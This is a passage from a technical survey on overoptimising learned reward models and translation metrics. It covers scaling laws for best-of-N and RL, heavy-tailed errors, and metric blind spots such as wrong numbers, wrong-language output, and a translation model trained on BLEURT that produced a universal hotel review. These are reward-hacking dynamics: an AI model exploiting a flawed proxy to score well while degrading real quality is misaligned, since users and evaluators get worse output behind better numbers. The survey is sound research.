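The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. The best-of-N curve starts with slope $\alpha$, peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and that form then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

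The first example explains the straight part of this curve. For any $N$ from 2 to 1,000, $a_N$ is about 1.3 times $d$, so if the scores were jointly normal, quality would rise almost linearly with $d$, with a slope of about $1.3r$. The $\beta$ term measures the departure from that line. Gao and colleagues interpret the constants similarly, attributing the shortfall in $\alpha$ to regressional effects and most of $\beta$ to extremal ones.

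Larger proxies tolerated more optimisation. For best-of-N selection, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ stayed the same and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than chance. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons improved the proxy, but four passes over 2,000 did not. A larger chatbot gained less from selection, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance.

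Reinforcement learning needed a much greater KL distance than best-of-N selection to achieve the same improvement, so we can't use KL distance to compare the two methods. Their results were more similar at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

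One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its true score, given by the large model, was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the top one was a description of a tornado, whose proxy score was higher, at 0.90, but whose true score was lower, at −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the top one was a definition of a pothole, with a true score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

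So the "true" judge makes mistakes too. The experiment is comparable to measuring only a reranker's error in copying COMET, with COMET's scores taken as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. The proxies and the judge also have the same architecture, so they may share errors that the experiment can't reveal.

### Very large errors

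Selecting texts with high scores may not improve quality if the score has rare but very large errors, even when those errors are unrelated to quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true quality plus an error and study how the expected quality of texts scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has light tails, as a normal distribution does, expected quality keeps rising, without limit if quality itself has no upper limit. If the error instead has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, and quality has much lighter tails, expected quality returns to the average because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error.

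Suppose the overrated 1% in the earlier example are of average quality instead of 3 standard deviations below it. Expected quality now peaks at 0.61 with 23 candidates and falls to 0.15 with 200, but it never falls below that of a random choice. Past the peak, higher scores go with lower quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly proves that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

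Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One model scored 16,000 texts generated by a language model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. Its scores for random token sequences were harder to interpret, but they were also consistent with light tails. A search for sequences with exceptionally high scores found only modest gains.

If reward models have light-tailed errors, something else must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that errors depend on quality, though they allow that Gao and colleagues' reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones. This dependence can limit selection even when a metric is unbiased at every level of quality. Suppose a metric scores very good and very bad candidates without error, but has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4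 for candidates within one standard deviation of average quality. The very highest scores nearly all go to these middling candidates, so stricter selection can't raise expected quality much beyond one standard deviation above average.

### How far a proxy can be trusted

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss in terms of the proxy's average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ over ordinary candidates. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the selected candidate falls short of a good alternative by at most

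$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N \varepsilon^2}$$

where $C$ is larger the more rarely the system generates candidates as good as that alternative. The first term shrinks as the list gets longer. The second grows because best-of-N selection can make a candidate up to $N$ times as probable, including one that the proxy badly overrates. With a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.03 for 8 candidates and 0.14 for 200. This is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues prove that there are situations in which the loss really does grow at this rate. They also observed a decline on school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose and then fell as $N$ increased.

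How large $N$ can safely be also depends on the proxy's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter judge and up to 8,192 candidates. Their theory puts the achievable gain roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence. For best-of-N selection $K$ is close to $\ln N - 1$, so the useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. The gain itself grows very slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 11%. In the experiments, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain for the smallest proxy, though a line in $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%. The theory gives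 no safe number for a particular metric, because that depends on how well its training data carry over to new inputs.

Measurements on unselected texts can predict the effect of very slight optimisation, but best-of-N selection is usually stronger. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) predicts how much human ratings will improve, and tests the predictions up to a KL divergence of 0.10. Choosing the better of two texts typically exceeds that limit. Of 2,101 best-of-N results, only four were within the tested range.

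A reward model's accuracy on benchmarks also predicts results after optimisation only weakly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds that the two have a weak positive correlation, and that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different outcomes. For nine strong reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), with accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5%, accuracy correlated at 0.71 with best-of-N results, but at only 0.35 without the weakest model. After reinforcement learning, all nine results were between 59.5 and 60.7, and their correlation with accuracy was −0.26. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the benchmark that best predicted the ranking of reward models under best-of-N selection had a Spearman coefficient of only 0.26.

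Part of the problem may be the choice of texts, as it is for rerankers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks often contain answers from other systems, while in training a reward model scores only the outputs of the model being trained. But even on those outputs, pairwise accuracy counts a mistake the same wherever it occurs in the ranking. *Whether or Where?* (2026) instead examines how well the proxy's top ranks match true quality within a fixed pool of candidates.

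Khalaf and colleagues use true scores for a sample of candidates to calculate the best $N$. They also test a softer rule, which picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda P_i}$ instead of always taking the highest score. In one experiment, they made a proxy agree perfectly with the true score except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where they reversed the relationship. For about 50 or more candidates, the softer rule with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave a true score about 10% higher than best-of-N selection.

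## Errors that metrics overlook

The previous section's examples assumed that a few bad candidates get very high scores. Researchers have found that metrics do overrate real translations with errors, ranging from a wrong year in an otherwise good sentence to output in the wrong language.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used MBR decoding to test COMET. They drew 100 sample translations for each of about 2,000 German and English sentences and selected one per sentence with COMET as the utility metric. For comparison, they made the same selection with BLEU and with chrF++, a version of chrF that also matches whole words. This method lets researchers find a metric's weaknesses without guessing them beforehand. If COMET hardly penalises some kind of error, translations with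 that error are selected too often, and researchers can find it by reading the selected translations.

In one example, the German source gives 1970 as the year a musician left his band, but the translation COMET selected gives 1980. In another, the name of the Algerian president, Tebboune, became "Tebboene". Most of the samples had the right number or name, so better candidates were available.

Amrhein and Sennrich compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source and checked the mismatches by hand. About 4.6% of the numbers were wrong in translations selected with chrF++, 7.2% with a 2020 version of COMET trained on direct assessments, and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM ratings. Beam search reproduced numbers more accurately than any of the selection methods. Some of its advantage arises because random samples contain more errors to begin with, but selecting from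 the same samples with chrF++ or BLEU left fewer wrong numbers than selecting with COMET.

The second part of the study measured how much a single error lowers the score. Amrhein and Sennrich took a human translation $h$ and made an altered copy $h'$, for example with one digit changed. They scored both with COMET against the same set $S$ of 100 samples and took the average difference:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \big( u(x, h', y) - u(x, h, y) \big)$$

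The two versions are otherwise identical, so $\Delta$ comes entirely from the alteration. As controls, they made the same changes to ordinary nouns and tried unrelated sentences. An altered number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, an altered name by 0.068 and an altered noun by 0.232. An unrelated sentence lowered it by more than 1.2.

The difference might be partly because changing a letter usually misspells a noun, while changing a digit gives another valid number, but replacing the whole word had a similar effect. For German–English, a different number lowered the score by an average of 0.064, a different name by 0.122 and a different noun by 0.320. The samples also contain wrong numbers, which might have masked some errors. With two human references instead, the average losses rose to 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360, so COMET still penalised wrong numbers least.

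These losses are small compared with the effect of wording. Two correct human translations of the same sentence differed in score by 0.111 on average, three times the loss for an altered number. COMET usually scores "1970" above "1980" when the sentences are otherwise the same. But candidates in a real list usually differ in other ways too, so one with the wrong year can rank first because its phrasing scores better.

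### Retraining on artificial errors

One remedy is to add such errors to the training data. Amrhein and Sennrich altered numbers and names in about 61,000 translations, subtracted a fixed penalty from each one's human rating, and added the altered translations to about 640,000 ordinary examples. The penalties are in standard deviations of the ratings. The table gives the average loss for each kind of alteration, and the last column gives the change in system-level Pearson correlation with human ratings, averaged over 18 language pairs.

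| Version of COMET | Altered number | Altered name | Altered noun | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 | – |
| Retrained, penalty 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 | +0.002 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 | −0.001 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 | +0.006 |

The largest penalty made the loss for an altered number ten times as large, but the selected translations improved much less. Their F1 score for numbers rose from 90.3% to 92.7% for translation into English and from 89.1% to 90.2% for translation into German, while beam search reached about 96% in both. Replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun. Adding more artificial data did not help, probably because the metric then had too few correct numbers to contrast with the wrong ones. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the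 underlying language model represents different numbers with very similar vectors, which later training can't easily separate.

The last column matters most for anyone choosing a metric. The retrained version is far more sensitive to wrong numbers, but its correlation with human ratings is almost the same. The correlation changed by less than 0.01 even for the two German–English directions, the only ones with artificial errors in the training data. A developer comparing the two versions by correlation alone would have no reason to prefer the retrained one.

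### Empty, irrelevant and wrong-language translations

Zouhar and colleagues used COMET and CometKiwi to score three kinds of worthless output. The table compares the average scores with those of a real translation system, on a scale where 0 should mean that no meaning survives.

| Output | COMET, into German | COMET, into English | CometKiwi, into German | CometKiwi, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
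| Real translation | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Nothing | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Fluent, unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated sentence, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

On average, empty outputs score far enough below real translations that a reranker would nearly always reject an empty candidate. But the scores of empty outputs vary with the source, and for 8 of 550 German–English sentences, CometKiwi scored an empty output above the real system's translation.

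Translations into the wrong language are a bigger problem. For English–Russian, COMET scored the correct Russian output at 0.853, Ukrainian translations of the same sentences at 0.797 and Chinese ones at 0.536. Fluent but unrelated Russian sentences scored 0.463. COMET at least has a Russian reference for comparison, but CometKiwi's input doesn't indicate which language the user wanted. This weakness matters more when developers train a translation model on such a metric.

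These errors are easy to catch without a better metric. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving a score of 0 to empty outputs and to outputs that a language identification program assigns to the wrong language, and checking the results with a word-matching metric. Numbers are harder to check automatically, because "3 pm" and "15:00" are both correct.

Learned metrics can also respond to features of a text that have nothing to do with its quality. Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of COMET with the year of the competition written in front of each translation. Average ratings had risen from 0.721 in 2019 to 0.749 in 2021. When they put "2019" in front of every translation in a test set, the average score was 0.737, and with "2021" it was 0.749. Real translations don't have years in front of them, but a subject or style could have the same effect if it was associated with high ratings in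 the training data.

### A hotel review that fits every source

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an English–German translation model to get high scores from BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference and ignores the source. The model began to produce a garbled German hotel review, praising the location and the helpful staff, regardless of the source. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Two almost identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 translations in the test set. The average BLEURT score rose by 15%, while BLEU fell to zero.

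Another metric, BARTScore, rates texts by the probability a language model assigns them, and training on it produced "Mallorca!" repeated many times. Yan and colleagues traced the hotel review to the translation model's training data, which contain many similar reviews. They think BLEURT's training data may have had the same bias.

Yan and colleagues found no such text for COMET, although Zouhar and colleagues cite the study as if it had found one. The null result is some evidence in COMET's favour, but it does not prove that no such text exists. Yan and colleagues recognised the failures because other metrics' scores fell sharply, and they note that this method would miss a flaw that all the metrics share.

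### Why ordinary tests miss these errors

Most of COMET's training ratings come from WMT competitions, where people rate the output of working translation systems. Very few of these translations are empty or in the wrong language, and wrong numbers are uncommon, so COMET has few examples from which to learn how serious these errors are. The problem is worse when COMET scores random samples, because they contain errors that are even rarer in the beam search output that dominated its early training data.

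Researchers then measure agreement on translations from later competitions, where the same errors are just as rare. If a metric overrates 1% of candidates, the share of pairs it ranks correctly barely changes, but selecting its top-scoring candidate from 200 can yield a bad translation (see the previous section).

Adding thousands of wrong numbers to COMET's training data only partly solved the problem, so the rarity of such errors can't be the whole explanation. But because they are rare, researchers need texts with these errors added deliberately.

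### What challenge sets show about newer metrics

A challenge set is a collection of such texts. Lavie and colleagues explain that at WMT, research teams build the sets, metric developers score them without choosing the texts, and the research teams then analyse the scores. The *Task description* for the 2026 campaign again invited challenge sets in all language pairs.

Some newer metrics still give high scores to output in the wrong language. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) compares metric scores for two translations of Japanese that should have been in Chinese, one entirely in English and one that mixed English with Chinese. MetricX-25 scored the English one higher in 16 of 18 cases, even with a Chinese reference, and CometKiwi did so in 17. It isn't obvious how good a mixed translation is, but it is hard to see why one with no Chinese should be better. The metric mr7.2.1, which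 prompts the language model Gemma 3 for a score, scored the mixed version higher every time.

Metrics based on language models can still miss these errors. UvA-MT is also based on Gemma 3, but it scores a translation by the probability of its tokens, and it scored the English version higher in 17 cases. It also gave a system whose output was almost entirely unreadable about the same score as the competition's real entries. Even mr7.2.1 scored some empty outputs in the top half of its range.

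Irrelevant text also remains a problem, especially when it follows a good translation. The CoDrift challenge set contains translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Lavie and colleagues report that CometKiwi and MetricX often give these translations high scores.

Smaller changes in meaning are harder to detect. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, paired translations by GPT-4o mini with altered copies. In 1,031 pairs the copy differed by a single error, such as "king" for "duke", and in another 334 it had only harmless changes, such as splitting a sentence differently. They tested MetricX-24, xCOMET (a newer relative of COMET that also marks errors) and GEMBA, a set of prompts for getting a score from a GPT model.

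The table shows how much more an error lowered a metric's score than a harmless change did, when the metric had no reference. Values are in standard deviations of that metric's score changes, and differences of up to about 0.2 could be due to chance.

| Error | xCOMET | MetricX-24 | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Chinese instead of English | 0.00 | −0.56 | 1.94 |
| Wrong word | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.50 |
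| Wrong pronoun | 0.30 | 1.46 | 1.23 |
| Missing subject | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Modern meaning of an ancient word | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Wrong title or rank | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Wrong tense | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

These figures are the published estimates minus the average for harmless changes. Quinjica and colleagues interpret a negative estimate to mean that a metric scored the faulty translation higher, but they standardised the score changes, which normally means subtracting each metric's average. A negative estimate then means only that the score fell less than usual. With harmless changes as the baseline, GEMBA does penalise a missing subject, an error they count among its failures.

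Their main conclusion still holds, because every metric has errors that it barely penalises. MetricX-24 is good at detecting wrong pronouns and missing subjects, possibly because its developers added artificial errors to its training data, but it penalised a translation into Chinese less than a harmless change. GEMBA easily detected the wrong language but was weakest on tense. The older, reference-based COMET penalised a wrong title no more than harmless changes. The learned metrics were trained on nothing like Classical Chinese, so they may do better on modern languages.

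Neither these tests nor the other challenge sets from 2025 repeat the experiment with wrong digits, so it is unclear how much better MetricX-25 or a language model would be at rejecting "1980" in place of "1970" among realistic candidates.

### Preferences between equally good translations

A metric can also distort selection without overlooking any error. GAMBIT+, a challenge set with 33 language pairs, contains source texts that mention a person's job without revealing their gender, each paired with a masculine and a feminine translation. Lavie and colleagues report that all ten metrics they analysed scored the two differently on average. Most scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. For some metrics the average gap was below 4%, which would hardly affect a comparison of systems. But when a reranker chooses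 between two candidates that differ only in gender, even a tiny gap decides the outcome, so a slight but consistent preference for masculine versions could remove nearly all the feminine ones.

According to *Hy-MT3*, judges based on language models agreed with annotators clearly better than COMET and xCOMET did on the WMT 2026 data. These judges can still miss anything their prompts don't ask about. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* compares CometKiwi and three metrics based on language models with a checklist of whether a translation works in its conversation. Among translations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, between 10% and 12% of each metric's top quarter scored 0.6 or less out of 1 on the checklist, and more than 60% of its bottom quarter scored at least 0.9. The same language model applied the checklist and produced the three metrics' scores, so those metrics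 disagree with the checklist because their instructions differ, not because the judge is weaker.

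## What human evaluations of reranked translations found

Challenge sets show which errors metrics overrate, but not how often a reranker selects translations with those errors. Measuring that requires human ratings of the selected translations. Studies that collected such ratings found results ranging from large improvements to clear degradation.

### Choosing with a QE model alone

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compares beam search with four ways of choosing among candidate translations. Annotators rated the translations from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). The large models came from a winning entry at WMT 2019, and the small ones were each trained on just over 200,000 sentence pairs. Asterisks mark ratings significantly better than beam search's.

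| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE alone | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned combination | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Tuned combination, then MBR decoding | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |

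The simplest method, best-of-N selection with COMET-QE from 200 candidates, raised the COMET score in all four settings. For English–Russian, the score rose from 0.536 to 0.621. Human ratings fell in all four settings. The two German drops are too small to draw conclusions from, but the Russian and French drops are about a third of a point.

A second evaluation, which used MQM and covered only the large models, supports this. Annotators found 204 major errors in the German translations that COMET-QE selected, compared with 139 for beam search. In the Russian translations, critical errors rose from 49 with beam search to 80 with COMET-QE. By these counts, the selected translations were worse than the beam search output, although Fernandes and colleagues report significance only for improvements.

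Freitag and colleagues found a similar pattern with two versions of COMET-QE. With the 2021 version, human ratings fell from 4.47 to 3.44 out of 6. With the 2020 version, they fell only to 4.05, while the average QE score rose from 36.0 to 60.6. Both versions had been the best QE metrics in recent WMT tests, but reranking with them still lowered human ratings.

### Combining scores, or comparing candidates with each other

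The tuned combination did much better with the same candidates. It adds up five scores for each candidate, four from QE models and one from the translation model's own log-probability:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k f_k(y)$$

Fernandes and colleagues chose the weights $w_k$ to maximise the selected translations' COMET scores on a validation set with references. The references aren't needed afterwards. The method therefore optimises COMET too, but with only five weights to set, it has little freedom to exploit COMET's flaws. If COMET-QE overrates a sentence unrelated to the source, the other four scores can outweigh the error.

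On a version of MQM where 100 is perfect, the tuned combination raised the Russian score from 79.8 to 86.0, and adding MBR decoding raised it to 86.8. Both methods made about half as many wrong word choices as beam search. In German, both methods made fewer mistakes with formal and informal address but more wrong word choices, and the overall score hardly changed.

MBR decoding with COMET helped the small models but not the large German one. For the large German model, COMET rose from 0.580 to 0.636, but the average human rating stayed the same and annotators counted 161 major errors, compared with 139 for beam search.

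Freitag and colleagues provided the best early evidence for MBR decoding, using BLEURT as the utility metric. Nine professional translators marked errors, and the table shows the resulting MQM penalties (lower is better) for English–German.

| Method | MQM penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.39 | 31.5 |
| Beam search | 2.03 | 34.3 |
| MBR decoding with BLEU | 1.86 | 34.7 |
| MBR decoding with chrF | 2.14 | 34.2 |
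| MBR decoding with YiSi | 2.45 | 34.2 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT, older version | 1.57 | 29.2 |
| MBR decoding with BLEURT, newer version | 1.66 | 25.4 |

Both BLEURT results were significantly better than beam search. With the newer version, major errors from inappropriate terminology fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions from 18 to 7. BLEU dropped by almost nine points, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the better translations. For German–English the penalty also fell, from 0.345 to 0.272, but beam search was already so good that the difference wasn't significant.

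When chrF or YiSi was the utility metric, its own score rose, but so did the annotators' penalties. These may be mild cases of degradation, though we don't know whether the increases in penalties are significant.

It also isn't clear that BLEURT is the best choice. In *RMBR* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2022), three annotators ranked four translations of each of 500 German sentences. MBR decoding with COMET won 28% of its comparisons, while beam search and MBR decoding with BLEURT or BLEU each won 12% or 13%. With win rates this low, about two-thirds of the comparisons must have been ties, perhaps because the 30 candidates came from beam search and were often nearly identical.

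MBR decoding compares samples with each other, so it only works if enough of them are good. With BLEURT, it failed when Freitag and colleagues replaced their 375-million-parameter translation model with one of 93 million parameters. The BLEURT score still rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55 out of 6.

The small model could have worsened the translations either through its candidates or through the samples used in place of references. Freitag and colleagues tested this by mixing the two models. BLEURT was 76.2 with candidates from the large model and reference samples from the small one, and 73.0 with the roles reversed. The quality of the candidates therefore mattered more, at least as measured by BLEURT.

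### When the generator is a strong language model

Most of these translation models were weak by later standards. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model from Google. They drew 128 samples for each source and had people rate the selected translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs. The same annotator rated every translation of a given source, so differences in annotators' strictness couldn't favour one method. The scores are MQM penalties from 0 to 25, and asterisks mark significant differences from greedy decoding in either direction.

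| Method | All six | English–German | Chinese–English | English–Swahili | English–Hausa | English–Hindi | English–Malayalam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 2.22 | 2.56 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 1.74 |
| Human reference | 1.80* | 2.52 | 2.42 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.50* | 1.94 |
| MBR decoding with MetricX | 1.59 | 2.38 | 3.15* | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| Best of 128 by MetricX-QE | 1.77* | 2.32 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 2.60* |
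| Rank-averaged ensemble | 1.27* | 1.89 | 2.49 | 0.75* | 0.85 | 0.78 | 1.31* |

Neither method that relied on a single metric improved on greedy decoding overall, and selecting translations with MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that needs no reference, gave significantly worse results. Malayalam accounted for more than half of the decline and Chinese–English for most of the rest, while the other four language pairs changed little.

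Kovacs and colleagues tested other metrics in some of the pairs. MBR decoding with COMET had penalties of 2.07 for German and 2.65 for Chinese, neither significantly different from greedy decoding's. Best-of-N selection with CometKiwi-23-XXL was significantly worse than greedy decoding for German, with a penalty of 2.96. Across all the metrics and language pairs, 24 tests compared selection by a single metric with greedy decoding. The selected translations were significantly worse in six tests and significantly better in none. The tests aren't independent, because those for the same pair share a baseline, but chance would normally produce only one or two significant results, and not all in the same direction.

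Dividing the Chinese–English penalties by type of error shows what went wrong.

| Method | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.42 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.56 |
| MBR decoding with MetricX | 0.28 | 2.57 | 0.30 | 3.15 |
| Best of 128 by MetricX-QE | 0.24 | 2.54 | 0.27 | 3.05 |
| MBR decoding with COMET | 0.32 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 2.65 |
| Rank-averaged ensemble | 0.37 | 1.80 | 0.32 | 2.49 |

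Selection by MetricX lowered the fluency penalty by a third but raised the accuracy penalty by half. Because the accuracy penalty was already the larger of the two, the total rose. In one example, a seller tells a customer that an order hasn't been sent and can't go out until the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX selected a translation in which the seller doesn't "have it in stock yet". This translation reads smoothly and got a much better MetricX score than the greedy translation, but the annotator gave it 10 penalty points for accuracy. CometKiwi-23-XXL and COMET both scored it below the greedy translation.

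The split is less clear in some languages. Across all six language pairs, MBR decoding with MetricX barely changed the fluency penalty, which went from 0.29 to 0.30. The accuracy penalty rose from 0.80 to 0.98, while the penalty for the remaining categories, such as style and terminology, fell from 0.43 to 0.30.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains from MBR decoding came mainly from better fluency and style. A modern language model is already fluent, so it has less to gain, and the metric's biases can outweigh that gain. The data fit this explanation well. The greedy translations had lower penalties than the professional reference in five of the six pairs, whereas beam search in Freitag and colleagues' English–German study made about five times as many errors as the reference.

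They also point out that MetricX doesn't use the source text, so a translation with a mistake shared by many samples can more easily be chosen. This can't be the main cause, because MetricX-QE does use the source and did worse overall. Unfamiliar subject matter doesn't seem to explain the failures either, since the results showed no clear pattern across news, reviews, manuals and other kinds of text.

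MetricX's agreement with annotators would have been a poor predictor of where using it to select translations would fail. When MetricX scored translations against the other samples, its scores had a Kendall coefficient of 0.289 with the annotators' scores for Chinese–English, the highest of the six language pairs, and 0.097 for Hindi, one of the lowest. Yet MBR decoding with MetricX did the most harm in Chinese–English and gave its best result in Hindi. The coefficients cover only the translations that people rated, most of which a metric had selected, and they may also reflect how difficult each source text was.

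### Averaging ranks across metrics

The ensemble that did best overall uses rank averaging. Each metric sorts the 128 samples from 0 (best) to 127 (worst), and the system outputs the sample with the lowest average rank over the $K$ metrics:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{rank}_k(y)$$

If a metric needs a reference, it first scores each sample against all the others, as in MBR decoding. Suppose three metrics rank the versions of the outbreak sentence as follows.

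| Candidate | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "predictably" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "on cue" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "with announcement" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |

The mistranslation loses because two of the three metrics rank it last, although Metric 1 ranks it first. "Predictably" wins even though only one metric ranks it first.

Ranks make it possible to combine metrics with different scales. They also limit the effect of a very large error. One absurdly high score could determine the outcome in an average of raw scores, but a rank can't be better than 0. The drawback is that a rank doesn't show whether a candidate is disastrous or just the worst of a good list.

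Kovacs and colleagues think the ensemble works because different metrics overrate different translations. For example, some metrics scored the "in stock" translation very well and others scored it poorly. Their other results support this explanation. When they used two metrics from one family, MetricX-QE to cut the list to 32 samples and MetricX to choose among those by MBR decoding, the penalty was 1.53, no better than greedy decoding. When they used a more varied set of metrics in the same two steps, the penalty was 1.27, as good as rank averaging over the full list and with less computation.

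The best ensemble included word-matching metrics such as BLEU, but leaving them out made almost no difference (1.28). It did not include CometKiwi or xCOMET, whose licences restrict commercial use. An ensemble that added these two did about as well as the other ensembles in Chinese–English (2.43) and slightly worse in English–German (2.07).

It may also be possible to reduce the problem while using only one metric. In *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) treat the table of scores that MBR decoding computes as a pattern plus noise, and keep only its strongest components before choosing a candidate. Scores on other automatic metrics improved, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than the human ratings for ensembles.

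### Longer lists and larger models

Test-time scaling means spending more computation each time a model is used instead of training a larger one. In translation, the simplest form is best-of-$N$ selection with a large $N$. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 candidates with Qwen2.5 models of five sizes and used the 2022 version of CometKiwi to select among them.

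In six language pairs with plenty of training data, the learned evaluation metrics kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 1,024. Much of the gain came from the first few candidates. For English–Chinese with the 7-billion-parameter model, xCOMET rose from 73.6 for one sample to 77.0 for the best of 8 and 79.1 for the best of 1,024. BLEU and chrF++ peaked at 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly.

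Four bilingual annotators then rated English–Japanese translations of 50 passages with ESA, where 100 is the best possible rating. The human reference averaged 73.5.

| Parameters | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

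These large improvements came from a single QE model, the method that did worst in the other studies. The baseline explains part of the difference. Tan and colleagues compare the best of 1,024 samples with one random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues compare the selected translation with greedy decoding. A random sample, especially from a small model, sometimes includes an improbable and wrong word that greedy decoding would have avoided. Greedy decoding without reranking may therefore achieve some of the gain in the table. The gains for the two smallest models are probably too large to explain this way, but it might explain the 5 or 6 points for the largest ones.

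Tan and colleagues write that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with one candidate, often by a wide margin. The table supports this only in part. The 3-billion-parameter model easily beats a single sample from the 7-billion model and beats one from the 14-billion model by two points, but it loses to the two largest models. The 14-billion model beats a single sample from the 72-billion model by 0.4 points, a difference too small to be meaningful with 50 passages.

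Generating so many candidates also takes a lot of compute, and for the same compute a larger model usually scored better on automatic metrics. The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception. With 8 to 16 candidates, it matched or beat a single sample from the 72-billion-parameter model with slightly less compute, and it needed at least 28 gigabytes of memory instead of 114.

Reranking went badly wrong for English–Icelandic. Qwen2.5 has trouble writing Icelandic, and some of its samples slip into Chinese. As the number of candidates grew, the learned metrics rose steadily while chrF++ dropped for every model except the largest. In one example, a single sample scored 0.30 on CometKiwi. The best of 256 samples scored 0.41 with some Chinese in the middle, and the best of 1,024 scored 0.80 even though it was almost entirely in Chinese.

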